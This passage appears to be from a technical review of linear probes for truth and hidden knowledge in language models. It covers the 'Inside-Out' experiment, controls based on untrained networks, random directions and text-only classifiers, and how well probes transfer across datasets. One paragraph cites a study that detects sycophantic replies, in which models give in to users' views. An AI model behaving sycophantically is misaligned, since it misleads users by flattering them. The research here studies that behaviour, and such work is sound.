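where Δ is a margin that rules out insignificant differences. The two sides make very different demands on an experiment. One good probe is enough for the left side, but the right side covers every external score that anyone could devise. Testing a few of them gives only a lower estimate of the maximum, so further baselines can shrink the gap for a given probe but never widen it.

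### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their questions ask whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. After filtering, each model had about 1,700 test questions.

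For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. They added the reference answer when it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers checked 1,080 labels by hand and estimated an accuracy above 99%. The labels were less reliable for questions about manufacturers, where an estimated 9% or so of the answers marked correct were wrong. Such errors matter most for K*, since a single wrong label can flip it.

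The probe is a logistic regression on the model's activations after it has read a question and a candidate answer. Its training set had 2,000 questions about other facts, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and got the incorrect answers by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. They chose this design because a model's answers are mostly correct when it has learned the relevant fact and mostly wrong otherwise, so a probe trained on an ordinary mixture could end up detecting only whether the model has learned the fact. When each question has both a correct and an incorrect answer, and the model has probably learned the fact, the probe has to separate the answers themselves. The researchers trained a probe on every layer and chose the one that did best on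 about 200 other questions.

### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

One of the questions for Gemma is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There are two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones. Gekhman and colleagues report these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | P(a\|q) | P_norm(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
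|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight correct-incorrect pairs. Under answer likelihood, "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but lower than "BMW". "Volvo Buses" has the lowest score of the six answers. The correct answer therefore scores higher in three of the eight pairs, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. Length normalisation moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8.

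P(True) does better. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than BMW, BMW engines and Stellantis and ties with BMW Group, while "Volvo" scores higher than only BMW engines and Stellantis. K counts the tie as zero, so it is 5/8, or 0.625. AUROC would count the tie as half a point, giving 0.6875.

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K is 8/8 and K* is 1. Some margins are small, with "Volvo" scoring 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. All six scores are below 0.5, so the probe would label every answer incorrect at the usual cut-off. The evidence for knowledge therefore comes only from the ranking.

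"Volvo Buses" was the reference answer, and Gemma did not write it in 1,000 attempts. Without it, answer likelihood would get three of the four remaining pairs right and P(True) would get two. When the researchers add a correct answer that the model never sampled, answer likelihood will almost certainly give it a low score. P(True) does not have this disadvantage, so it is the more important comparison for the probe.

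### Results

The probe had a higher average K than any of the external scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40% (a K of 0.70 rather than 0.50, for example). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best external score throughout. For Llama, the probe beat P(True) by only a small margin, but its lead over the two likelihood scores was considerably larger. Comparing the probe with answer likelihood alone would therefore have made far more of Llama's knowledge look hidden, even though asking the model to check an answer reveals part of it.

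In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues report that in 9% of the questions the model never generated the reference answer, yet the probe scored it above every incorrect candidate. Their stricter figure, 7.2%, counts only questions where none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording, the reference answer had a likelihood below 0.01, and K* was 1.

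The likelihood condition should exclude very few cases. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would be absent from 1,000 independent samples only about 4 times in 100,000. The difference between 9% and 7.2% may therefore come from questions like the Volvo one, where the model missed the reference answer but gave a correct answer in different words. Luck is also unlikely to explain most of the perfect rankings, at least on some relations. The spouse questions had more than 200 distinct candidates on average, and a random score would rarely put the right one first.

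The gain was smaller when the researchers used the probe to answer questions. They let each method choose one of the sampled answers:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest P(a\|q) | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |

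The probe improved on the greedy answer by 12% in relative terms but on answer likelihood by only 1.4 points. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, it gained half a point over likelihood. The comparison does not include P(True), the strongest external score on K. The probe's accuracy rose to 32.0% when the reference answer was added to the candidates. This is not a usable method because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows that many of the losses come from good answers that the model never generates.

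### Baselines that the comparison left out

The definition requires the probe to beat all external scores, and *Inside-Out* tested it against three. P(True) used a single prompt without solved examples. The researchers also tried asking the model for a numerical confidence, but dropped this after poor early results. They did not fine-tune a model to judge answers. The significance tests show that the probe's lead over these three scores is unlikely to be noise, but they can't show whether it would beat a better external score.

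The probe also had 4,000 labelled answers and a choice of layer, which the external scores lacked. Fitting a logistic regression to the two likelihoods and P(True), using the same labels, would be a simple way to reduce this imbalance. It would still count as external because it uses only token probabilities. Fine-tuning would probably be an even stronger baseline, given how much it improved self-evaluation in Kapoor and colleagues' tests.

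The probe may have learned a shortcut from its training data. Each correct training answer matched the reference answer, whereas the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd wording. The probe could therefore have learned partly to score neatly written names higher, and the reference answers the researchers added to the test questions are also neatly written. This would not easily explain the Volvo ranking, because "BMW" is as neatly written as "Volvo". A classifier trained on the wording of the same answers would show how much the shortcut contributes.

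To be useful, the definition also needs a limit on how elaborate an external score may be. Llama-3-8B uses a matrix to turn its final vector of 4,096 numbers into more than 128,000 next-token scores, so someone with all the output probabilities could in principle recover the vector and fit a probe to it. Without a limit, a last-layer probe would therefore have an external equivalent, and only information that the model loses before the last layer could count as hidden.

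### Later tests of the claim

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares a linear probe with the model's raw preference for one reply over the other. Models read a set of premises and answered YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Qwen3-0.6B replied YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%, while the probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were absent from the probe's training data. But the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. In Qwen3-8B, the probe reached 0.989 and the score difference reached 0.980.

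Most of the apparent gap in the small model came from a badly placed threshold. Its score for YES was always higher than its score for NO, but by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

This explanation doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which changing the threshold doesn't affect. The probe's advantage in ranking is more relevant, and it was small, at about 0.08 in the smallest model and 0.01 in the largest. But the tasks differ in that the premises contain everything a model needs to judge a conclusion, while the questions about spouses and record labels depend on recalling obscure facts.

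The probe's advantage was larger on a task that the small model could only partly do. Villuri and colleagues described a walk on a grid and asked the model whether it ends at a given position. For walks of two or three steps, the probe scored 0.704 and the YES–NO difference scored 0.587. For walks of four to six steps, both were close to chance. If probes have the largest advantage where a model is partly competent, they may also have a large advantage on obscure facts, but nobody has tested this directly.

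In the same experiments, four solved examples raised the small model's accuracy on the logic task from 50% to about 82%, but raised the AUROC of its YES–NO difference only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly moved the threshold. If they work the same way on factual questions, adding few-shot examples to P(True) in *Inside-Out* would have narrowed the gap in K only slightly, and the missing fine-tuned baseline is the more serious omission.

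Villuri and colleagues also let the models write their own conclusions. In this setting, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For Qwen3-4B under strict labels, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without activations. Not every dataset has such shortcuts. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a baseline that used word frequencies and the lengths of questions and answers, and found that this baseline could not account for the paper's probe results.

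Another open question is whether a probe detects something specific to the model it probes. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly from either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. Over full test sets, the other model's activations generally worked about as well. One reason is that models tend to get the same questions right, with about 80% agreement on factual ones. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths.

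This supports the idea that a model has some private information about its factual recall, but not much. It does not directly replicate *Inside-Out*, because these probes read only the question and so can't rank candidate answers. The corresponding test for *Inside-Out* would have a second model read each question with each candidate answer, and fit a probe to that model's activations. If this probe found "Volvo Buses" as well as the probe on Gemma did, the Gemma probe's success would not be evidence of information specific to Gemma.

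Evidence from larger models supports part of the *Inside-Out* account. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) profiled 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that factual errors in frontier models come mainly from failures to recall stored facts. It also found that letting a model reason before it answers can help with recall. *Inside-Out* did not try reasoning, which is another external method, and a fact that emerges after a little reasoning is not hidden by the definition.

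None of these comparisons checks whether the model's training data contained the fact. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on the gap between internal knowledge and output for rarely doing so. The check would be especially useful when the probe ranks first an answer that the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts. If the training data contain the fact, a failure of recall is a plausible explanation. If they don't, the probe must have ranked the answer first for some other reason, such as general associations between names.

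## Probes on untrained networks and classifiers that see only the text

A probe can outscore every prompt because of the wording of the statements or the flexibility of the fitting procedure, and not because of what the model knows. Researchers check for this by repeating the test with one ingredient removed:

| Control | What researchers remove | What a score as high as the probe's would mean |
|---|---|---|
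| Same probe on an untrained network | Everything the model learned from text | The architecture and the labels are enough |
| Random direction in the trained network | The fitting of the probe to labels | So many directions separate the classes that fitting adds little |
| Text-only classifier | The model | The wording gives away the labels |

### What an untrained network passes to a probe

An untrained network knows nothing about the world, but its activations still depend on its input. It turns "China" into a random vector, which is the same every time and differs from the one for "Canada". Its attention blocks then mix these vectors. When the random weights are small, attention gives every earlier position about the same weight, so after one layer the activation at the full stop is roughly

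h ≈ e(full stop) + (1/n) Σ A e(tᵢ)

Here e(t) is the random vector for token t, A is the attention block's random matrix and n is the number of tokens. A linear probe multiplies h by its weights w, which gives

w · h ≈ constant + (1/n) Σ s(tᵢ), where s(t) = w · A e(t)

The probe therefore gives every word a score and adds up the scores. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred different words, it can give each word almost any score that helps fit the labels. This sketch leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the later layers, but it explains why a probe on an untrained network behaves much like a classifier that counts words.

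Suppose a dataset has 40 statements about which country a city is in, with these labels (invented for illustration):

| Last word | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 2 |
| Any other country | 12 | 18 |

A probe that has learned only to give "China" a high score labels those ten statements true and the other 30 false. It gets 8 + 18 = 26 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 65%, and its AUROC is also 0.65. It would do equally well on new cities with the same proportions, without any knowledge of geography. Marks and Tegmark choose false countries in a way that makes roughly half of the statements ending in "China" true. With that balance, the word would no longer predict whether a statement is true, and the probe's accuracy would fall to about 50%.

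Evidence that random networks preserve this much information is older than truth probes. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to label words with their parts of speech from the activations of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. For comparison, they also gave each word its most frequent label in the training data. The accuracies, in per cent, depended heavily on how much labelled data the classifier had:

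| Labelled data used | Most frequent label for each word | Untrained network, first layer | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| All (about 50,000 sentences) | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

With all the labels, a classifier trained on the untrained network's activations comes within about 3 points of one trained on the best trained network's. With 1% of the labels, it does worse than a simple lookup of each word. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their labels, which takes a lot of data. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from an activation, and these did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. Training apparently replaces some of the information about the exact input with more useful information.

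A linear probe would have less capacity to memorise than their classifiers, which had a hidden layer. Truth probes are also usually trained on only hundreds or thousands of labels, which should make memorising harder still. But many truth datasets repeat one sentence pattern with a small set of words, so a few hundred labels may be enough to learn which words go with "true".

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) tested what random networks preserve about whole sentences. The networks had random weights but used pretrained word vectors as input, so they were not wholly untrained. Across ten standard tasks, the best random network scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, both of which are trained sentence encoders.

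Three of their diagnostic tests are relevant to truth probes. In the first column of this table, the classifier had to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Guessing gives about 50% in the other two columns.

| Encoder | Which word is present | Were two adjacent words swapped? | Was a word replaced with an odd one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection, ignores word order | 97.1 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
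| Random LSTM | 94.1 | 55.2 | 49.7 |
| Random echo state network | 92.4 | 62.9 | 49.7 |
| InferSent (trained) | 93.5 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| SkipThought (trained) | 79.9 | 69.4 | 54.5 |

The random networks preserve a sentence's words almost perfectly and some of their order. They fail on the odd-word test, in which Wieting and Kiela chose each replacement word so that the new word pairs were about as common as the old ones. This test is the most similar to judging truth, because the answer depends on what the words mean together. The trained encoders of the time did little better, so the test also shows how hard such judgements are without a larger model. (An echo state network is another kind of random recurrent network.)

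### The untrained control on true and false statements

For a modern language model, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports this control on statements about which class an animal belongs to. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, took the activations at layer 12, fitted four types of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest:

| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
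|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mass-mean | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier that seeks the widest gap) | 0.50 | 1.0 |

They conclude that simple probes can't construct a truth direction by themselves and that the direction comes from pretraining. The evidence is strong for this dataset, since even the most flexible probe had accuracy close to chance.

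The 0.58 for the mass-mean probe could be chance or a weak cue in the wording, depending on the size of the test set. If a score carries no information, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(n_true + n_false + 1) / (12 × n_true × n_false)]

The AUROC of a probe that has learned nothing has a standard deviation of about 0.08 on 50 test statements, half of them true, and 0.026 on 500. A result of 0.58 could easily be chance with 50 statements but would be hard to attribute to chance with 500.

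Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 because it separates true from false statements best in the trained model, but there is no reason to expect it to be the best layer of a random network. Probes on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs did better at the first layer than at the second (93.8% and 90.5% with all the labels), and each further random layer mixes the words more. A stricter control would search all the layers of the untrained network, as researchers usually do for the trained one.

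The choice of dataset probably matters even more. Wording alone predicts the labels almost perfectly on the number comparisons, so a probe on an untrained network might score far above 0.58 there. A near-chance result on one dataset is therefore no substitute for running the control on another.

A probe that succeeds on a trained network and fails on one with random weights may still not be detecting truth, because pretraining teaches a model which words tend to occur together as well as facts. A probe that detects only probable text would produce the same result. Researchers could narrow down the explanations by keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them, as Wieting and Kiela in effect did. If the probe still scored well, it would need only the word vectors and not the model's later processing.

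*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) fits truth classifiers repeatedly while a network trains. The networks are tiny transformers with one to three attention layers, and they read invented facts in pairs. Both facts in a pair are true or both are false, so a network that detects whether the first is true can predict the second better. The classifiers' data is always half true and half false, whatever the mix in the network's training data. Tracking the classifiers' scores during training can show when truth becomes readable, which a comparison of random and finished weights can't. But results from networks trained on invented pairs are weak evidence of how much a probe could read from an untrained Llama.

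### Random directions in a trained network

A different control keeps the trained model but draws the probe's weights at random. It appears mostly in work on a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS pairs each question with the answer "yes" and again with "no", then searches, without truth labels, for a direction along which the two versions get confident probabilities that add up to about one.

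A replication of CCS tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and GPT-J. It kept only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate, and it repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. On some of the easier datasets, random directions averaged 75% accuracy. CCS and supervised probes did better, but comparing them with the chance accuracy of 50% would have exaggerated how much their training contributed.

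Part of the reason is the scoring. CCS can't tell which side of its direction is "true", so the evaluation reverses all the labels if accuracy is below 50%. A random direction that is wrong 70% of the time is therefore scored as 70% accurate. If the activations held no information, this rule would raise average accuracy only slightly above 50% on a reasonably large test set, so most of the 25 points above 50% must come from the activations.

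A simple model gives an idea of how much information that requires. Suppose the activations for the two answers form two clusters centred at +m and −m, with the same spread σ in every one of d dimensions. Averaged over random directions, and with the reversal rule,

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(|m| / (σ√d))

For the average accuracy to be 75%, the distance |m| from the midpoint to each cluster centre must equal σ√d, where σ is the spread and d is the number of dimensions. UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the centres would have to be 32 spreads from the midpoint, and a good probe would almost never make a mistake. But CCS, fitted on all the datasets together, was right only about 92% of the time. A more plausible explanation is that the activations vary mainly along a few directions, and that the correct answer strongly affects some of them.

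The replication further supports this. It fitted 20 CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, and the second probe was still right about 91% of the time. This does not show that the model has 20 distinct representations of truth, because the probes may all be separating the same two clusters along different directions. Removing the direction between the two clusters' averages reduced accuracy to about 50%.

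*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that a prominent direction can represent something other than the right answer. The researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard clustering methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and the clustering methods and many of the CCS probes learned to detect the added word instead. A supervised logistic regression worked well in all their experiments. Labels help a great deal on data like these because they determine which of several prominent features the probe uses.

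A high score for random directions therefore indicates a different problem from a high score on an untrained network. It suggests that the trained model separates the two answers clearly, which is evidence that the information is there, but it undermines any claim that one particular probe has found *the* truth direction. Random directions would probably score lower as ordinary truth probes, because those classify separate statements, which differ in topic as well as truth, whereas CCS compares two versions of the same question.

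### A floor from the wording

To estimate the text-only floor, Garg, whose preprint has a single author, represented each statement by its words, pairs of adjacent words, and sequences of two to four characters. He gave more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset as a whole, tried linear and nonlinear classifiers, and chose among them using part of the training data. These are some of the resulting floors for Marks and Tegmark's datasets, including the three given earlier:

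| Statements | Text-only accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "x is larger than y" | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| "x is smaller than y" | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Cities | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |

Most of the floors are near 0.5, but the floor for common claims is clearly higher, and the floor for translations may be too. The number comparisons are so easy because one number is often enough to tell whether the sentence is true. If the numbers run from the fifties to the nineties, a sentence ending in "larger than ninety-six" is almost always false, whatever the first number is.

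A shortcut learned from one kind of sentence often fails on another, so transfer between datasets can separate a probe from the wording. Garg trained his text classifiers on the same source datasets as Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes on Llama-2 and applied both to the same new datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on | Text-only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
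| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Headroom is the distance between the floor and the ceiling, or how far a probe could rise above what the wording already provides. For the first row, with a ceiling of 1, the share of it that the probe recovers is

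(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.48 / 0.51 ≈ 0.94

The 95% interval for this floor runs from 0.44 to 0.55, and either end gives a share between 0.93 and 0.95.

Assuming a ceiling of 1 can only make the recovered share too low, since a lower ceiling would reduce the headroom by which a positive result is divided. The share could also be too high if the floor is underestimated, because a better text classifier might find cues that this one missed. Garg therefore treats the shares as approximate.

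Of the two high-scoring transfers, the one in the second row is better evidence for a representation of truth. On the translations, probable statements tend to be true, and Marks and Tegmark's detector of probable text was accurate there. The 0.94 therefore rules out a simple wording cue, but the probe could still be detecting probable text. With "not" added, probable statements tend to be false, so a detector of probable text would have done badly. The probes in the second row still reach 0.96 and 0.99 on those statements.

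### Why a floor can fall below chance

An accuracy of 0.00, like an AUROC of 0, means that the classifier separates true from false perfectly but with the labels reversed. The text classifier learned from "larger than" sentences that "than ninety-six" goes with "false", so it also labels "smaller than ninety-six" sentences false, although they are almost always true.

The 13B probe's score of 0.07 on this transfer looks much the same. The probe could have learned which position holds the larger number, or something equivalent, rather than whether the sentence is true. The 70B probe scores 0.55, so it doesn't reverse the labels, but it doesn't transfer either.

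The floor of 0.35 on negated cities has another cause. That dataset repeats every city-country pair from the original with "not" inserted and the label reversed. Garg's chosen classifier had memorised some of the original pairs and gave them their old labels. The linear classifier memorised less and scored 0.47. The 70B probe's 0.37 is close to the floor, but it may not have memorised pairs. A probe that responds to the association between a city and its country would also fail when "not" appears.

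Garg does not compute a share of headroom for these two transfers. With 0.00 as the floor, the 13B probe would recover 7% of the headroom, even though it does far worse than guessing. It is sensible to compare the probe with chance (0.5) as well as with the text classifier, and to treat a strongly reversed score as a sign of what both may have learned.

### Wording cues in question-answering data

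Short, uniform statements are easier to balance than answers in ordinary sentences. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, which pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 questions. They gave a logistic regression six features of each answer:

- the number of negations
- whether it opens with a negation
- how often it hedges
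- its number of words
- the average length of its tokens
- how much its vocabulary varies

The classifier's input did not include the question, and both answers to a question were always in the same set, training or test. Its accuracy was 0.689 and its AUROC was 0.715. The negation features mattered most, and without them the AUROC fell to 0.592. TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, so the right answer is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the negation is often appropriate, but a classifier can use it without representing why it is appropriate.

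In *The Confidence Manifold*, an internal score reached 0.93 on TruthfulQA, while P(True) reached only 0.48. A classifier that sees only the text scores about 0.72, and the internal score beats that by about 0.21, less than half of its lead over P(True). This comparison is rough because the two studies may not have used the same answers. The text-only result also suggests that the misconceptions in this dataset may share features of wording.

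In HaluEval, a benchmark of accurate and invented answers, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the same six features separate them with an AUROC of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval, so it contains the same cue. The features reach 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, but only 0.525 on BoolQ.

Researchers can lower the floor by removing items. Namjoo and colleagues score each pair of answers by how strongly it reinforces the surface differences in the whole dataset, remove the worst pair, refit the classifier, and repeat until its AUROC falls to a chosen limit. They then put back any pairs that don't push it over the limit. For TruthfulQA, this leaves 476 pairs, on which the classifier has an AUROC of 0.528. The procedure balances only the six features it measures, so other cues may remain.

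A text-only baseline also has to exclude pretrained language models. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to choose between TruthfulQA answers without seeing the question, was right 83% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from style, but the model's pretraining data also included text about the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. Its score therefore reflects both wording and knowledge, and subtracting it from a probe's score would remove part of what the probe is meant to detect.

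Even a simple word-based classifier can score nearly as well as activation probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares the two at detecting sycophantic replies, meaning those that gave in to the user's view. A classifier on the replies' words had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 for Gemma-3-12B on factual and opinion questions, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. The activation probes were only 0.01 to 0.03 better for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 better for Llama. Such a small gap leaves little of the probes' score that only activations can explain, but it doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording, since activations and text can carry the same information separately.

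*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* applies a text-only control to a different target, whether a model will answer a question correctly. The probe reads the activation just before the answer begins. The strongest baseline is the best of four classifiers, each using one type of input: the question's words, its length and similar features, its subject area, or a label for its expected difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat this baseline by 2.4 percentage points, but on obscure questions alone it lost by 2.5 points. Both differences are within the variation between test splits, and choosing the best of 29 layers slightly favours the probe.

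Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result, with the probe leading by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. About 83% of this lead remained after the evaluation left out questions that the model refused to answer, so the probe was not simply detecting refusals. One weakness is that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, graded both models' answers. Because the labels in this task depend on which questions each model gets right, researchers have to recompute the text-only floor for every model, whereas fixed statements about cities need only one floor for all models.

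## Whether the margin lasts on new topics and wordings

Zero-shot prompting uses no training data, so it works the same way on every dataset. A probe is trained on particular statements, and its lead over prompting may depend on how closely the test statements resemble them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the two methods across 16 models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* concludes that common probes do not find a reliable direction that transfers, and that in some settings they do worse than zero-shot prompting.

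### A matched test

In a fair comparison on new data, the researcher uses a source other than the test set to fit the probe's weights and choose its layer and its cut-off between true and false. The solved examples in a few-shot prompt and the cut-off for P(True) or answer likelihood also come from such a source.

A cut-off chosen on one topic may not work on another. In an invented example, P(True) is usually about 0.70 for true statements about animals and 0.50 for false ones, so the best cut-off is 0.60. For statements about companies, the typical scores are 0.55 and 0.35. With the cut-off from the animals, the method calls nearly every company statement false and its accuracy falls to about 50%, although it still ranks true statements above false ones. A probe's scores can shift in the same way. AUROC measures how well the ranking transfers, and accuracy with the old cut-off measures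 how well the method would work for someone who has no labels for the new topic.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measures transfer as the share of a margin that a probe keeps:

share kept = average margin on new datasets / average margin on the training dataset

The probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, and the margin was their lead over always naming the more common class. On new datasets, a probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its margin, which fell from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. The margins kept for Gemma and Qwen were −54% and −14%, so their probes did worse than always naming the more common class. Transfer can therefore differ greatly between models even with the same procedure. These results don't show whether the Llama probe would still beat a prompt, because they only compare it with naming the more common class.

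### From one training dataset to 41

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, ran an early version of the matched test. They began by training on TruthfulQA alone, using LLaMA2-7B-chat, and testing on eight other datasets. Their "Self-Eval" baseline asks the model whether an answer is correct and allows only "correct" or "wrong" as a reply. It had five solved examples on TruthfulQA and none on the other datasets. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

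| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Self-Eval | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The logistic probe beat Self-Eval by 19 points on TruthfulQA but lost to it by 9 points elsewhere. On the science questions in SciQ, it lost by 31 points. Fine-tuning failed similarly, which suggests that the narrow training data caused the problem. For example, TruthfulQA's correct answers contain unusually many negations, and a method that learned this cue would gain nothing from it on SciQ.

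Liu, Chen and colleagues then collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They trained on up to 800 examples from each of 41 datasets, which covered 14 of the types, including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and fact-checking. The eight test datasets came from the other three types: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probe read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. The researchers selected these heads by fitting a preliminary probe to each of the model's 1,024 heads and keeping the best one or two for each training dataset.

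They tested three degrees of transfer. In the cross-task setting, the training data contained no datasets of the same type as the test dataset. The cross-domain setting added other datasets of that type, and the in-domain setting also added training examples from the test dataset.

The baselines followed nearly the same rule. "Probability" compares an answer's likelihood, averaged per token for long answers, with a tuned cut-off. In the cross-task test on short-answer questions, Self-Eval and Probability both used five solved examples from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and Probability also used the cut-off that worked best there. For sentence completion, the examples and the cut-off came from easy science questions. For summaries, Probability used a dataset of sentences written from tables of facts, while Self-Eval had no examples because the texts were too long. For SciQ, the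 examples came from TriviaQA in the cross-domain setting and from SciQ's own training data in the in-domain setting.

| Setting | Self-Eval | Probability | Logistic probe | Mass-mean probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 64.8 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 70.5 | 77.7 |
| Cross-domain | 66.1 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 76.1 |
| In-domain | 68.7 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 85.2 |

With varied training data, the probes reached about 70% on unfamiliar tasks, which the paper reports is 14 points above a probe trained on one dataset. The better probe led the better prompting baseline by 10.4 points in-domain and by 5.7 points cross-task, roughly half as much. Fine-tuning on the same data beat both probes in all three settings, so the probes have no lead if fine-tuning counts as a baseline.

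The variety of training data mattered much more than the quantity. With ten examples from each dataset, the probes did about as well as with 800. *The Confidence Manifold* also reports that probes transferred better when trained jointly on several datasets than on TruthfulQA alone, although GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points. Probes on a large model may need less variety. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B also worked on the other four, though not on some forms of lying.

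The cross-task lead of 5.7 points depends heavily on the model. For LLaMA2-13B-chat, Self-Eval reached 72.7% and the better probe led by only 1.2 points. For Mistral-7B the lead was 12.8 points, but this was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Its Self-Eval accuracy was exactly 50.0% on one dataset and 50.8% on another, about what a model would score by always giving the same reply. Self-Eval had no tuned threshold, so a badly placed one may explain some of these failures. The study reports only accuracy, which isn't enough to tell whether it does.

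The cross-task split is also less strict than it looks. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for four of the eight test datasets and several of the training datasets, while the right answers came from the original data. A probe could therefore learn to recognise GPT-4's style and rely on it in a new task. Two of the test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, also supplied training data in which GPT-4 had expanded the short answers into sentences. Training and testing a text-only classifier on the same split, as in Garg's transfer floors, would show how much these cues contribute.

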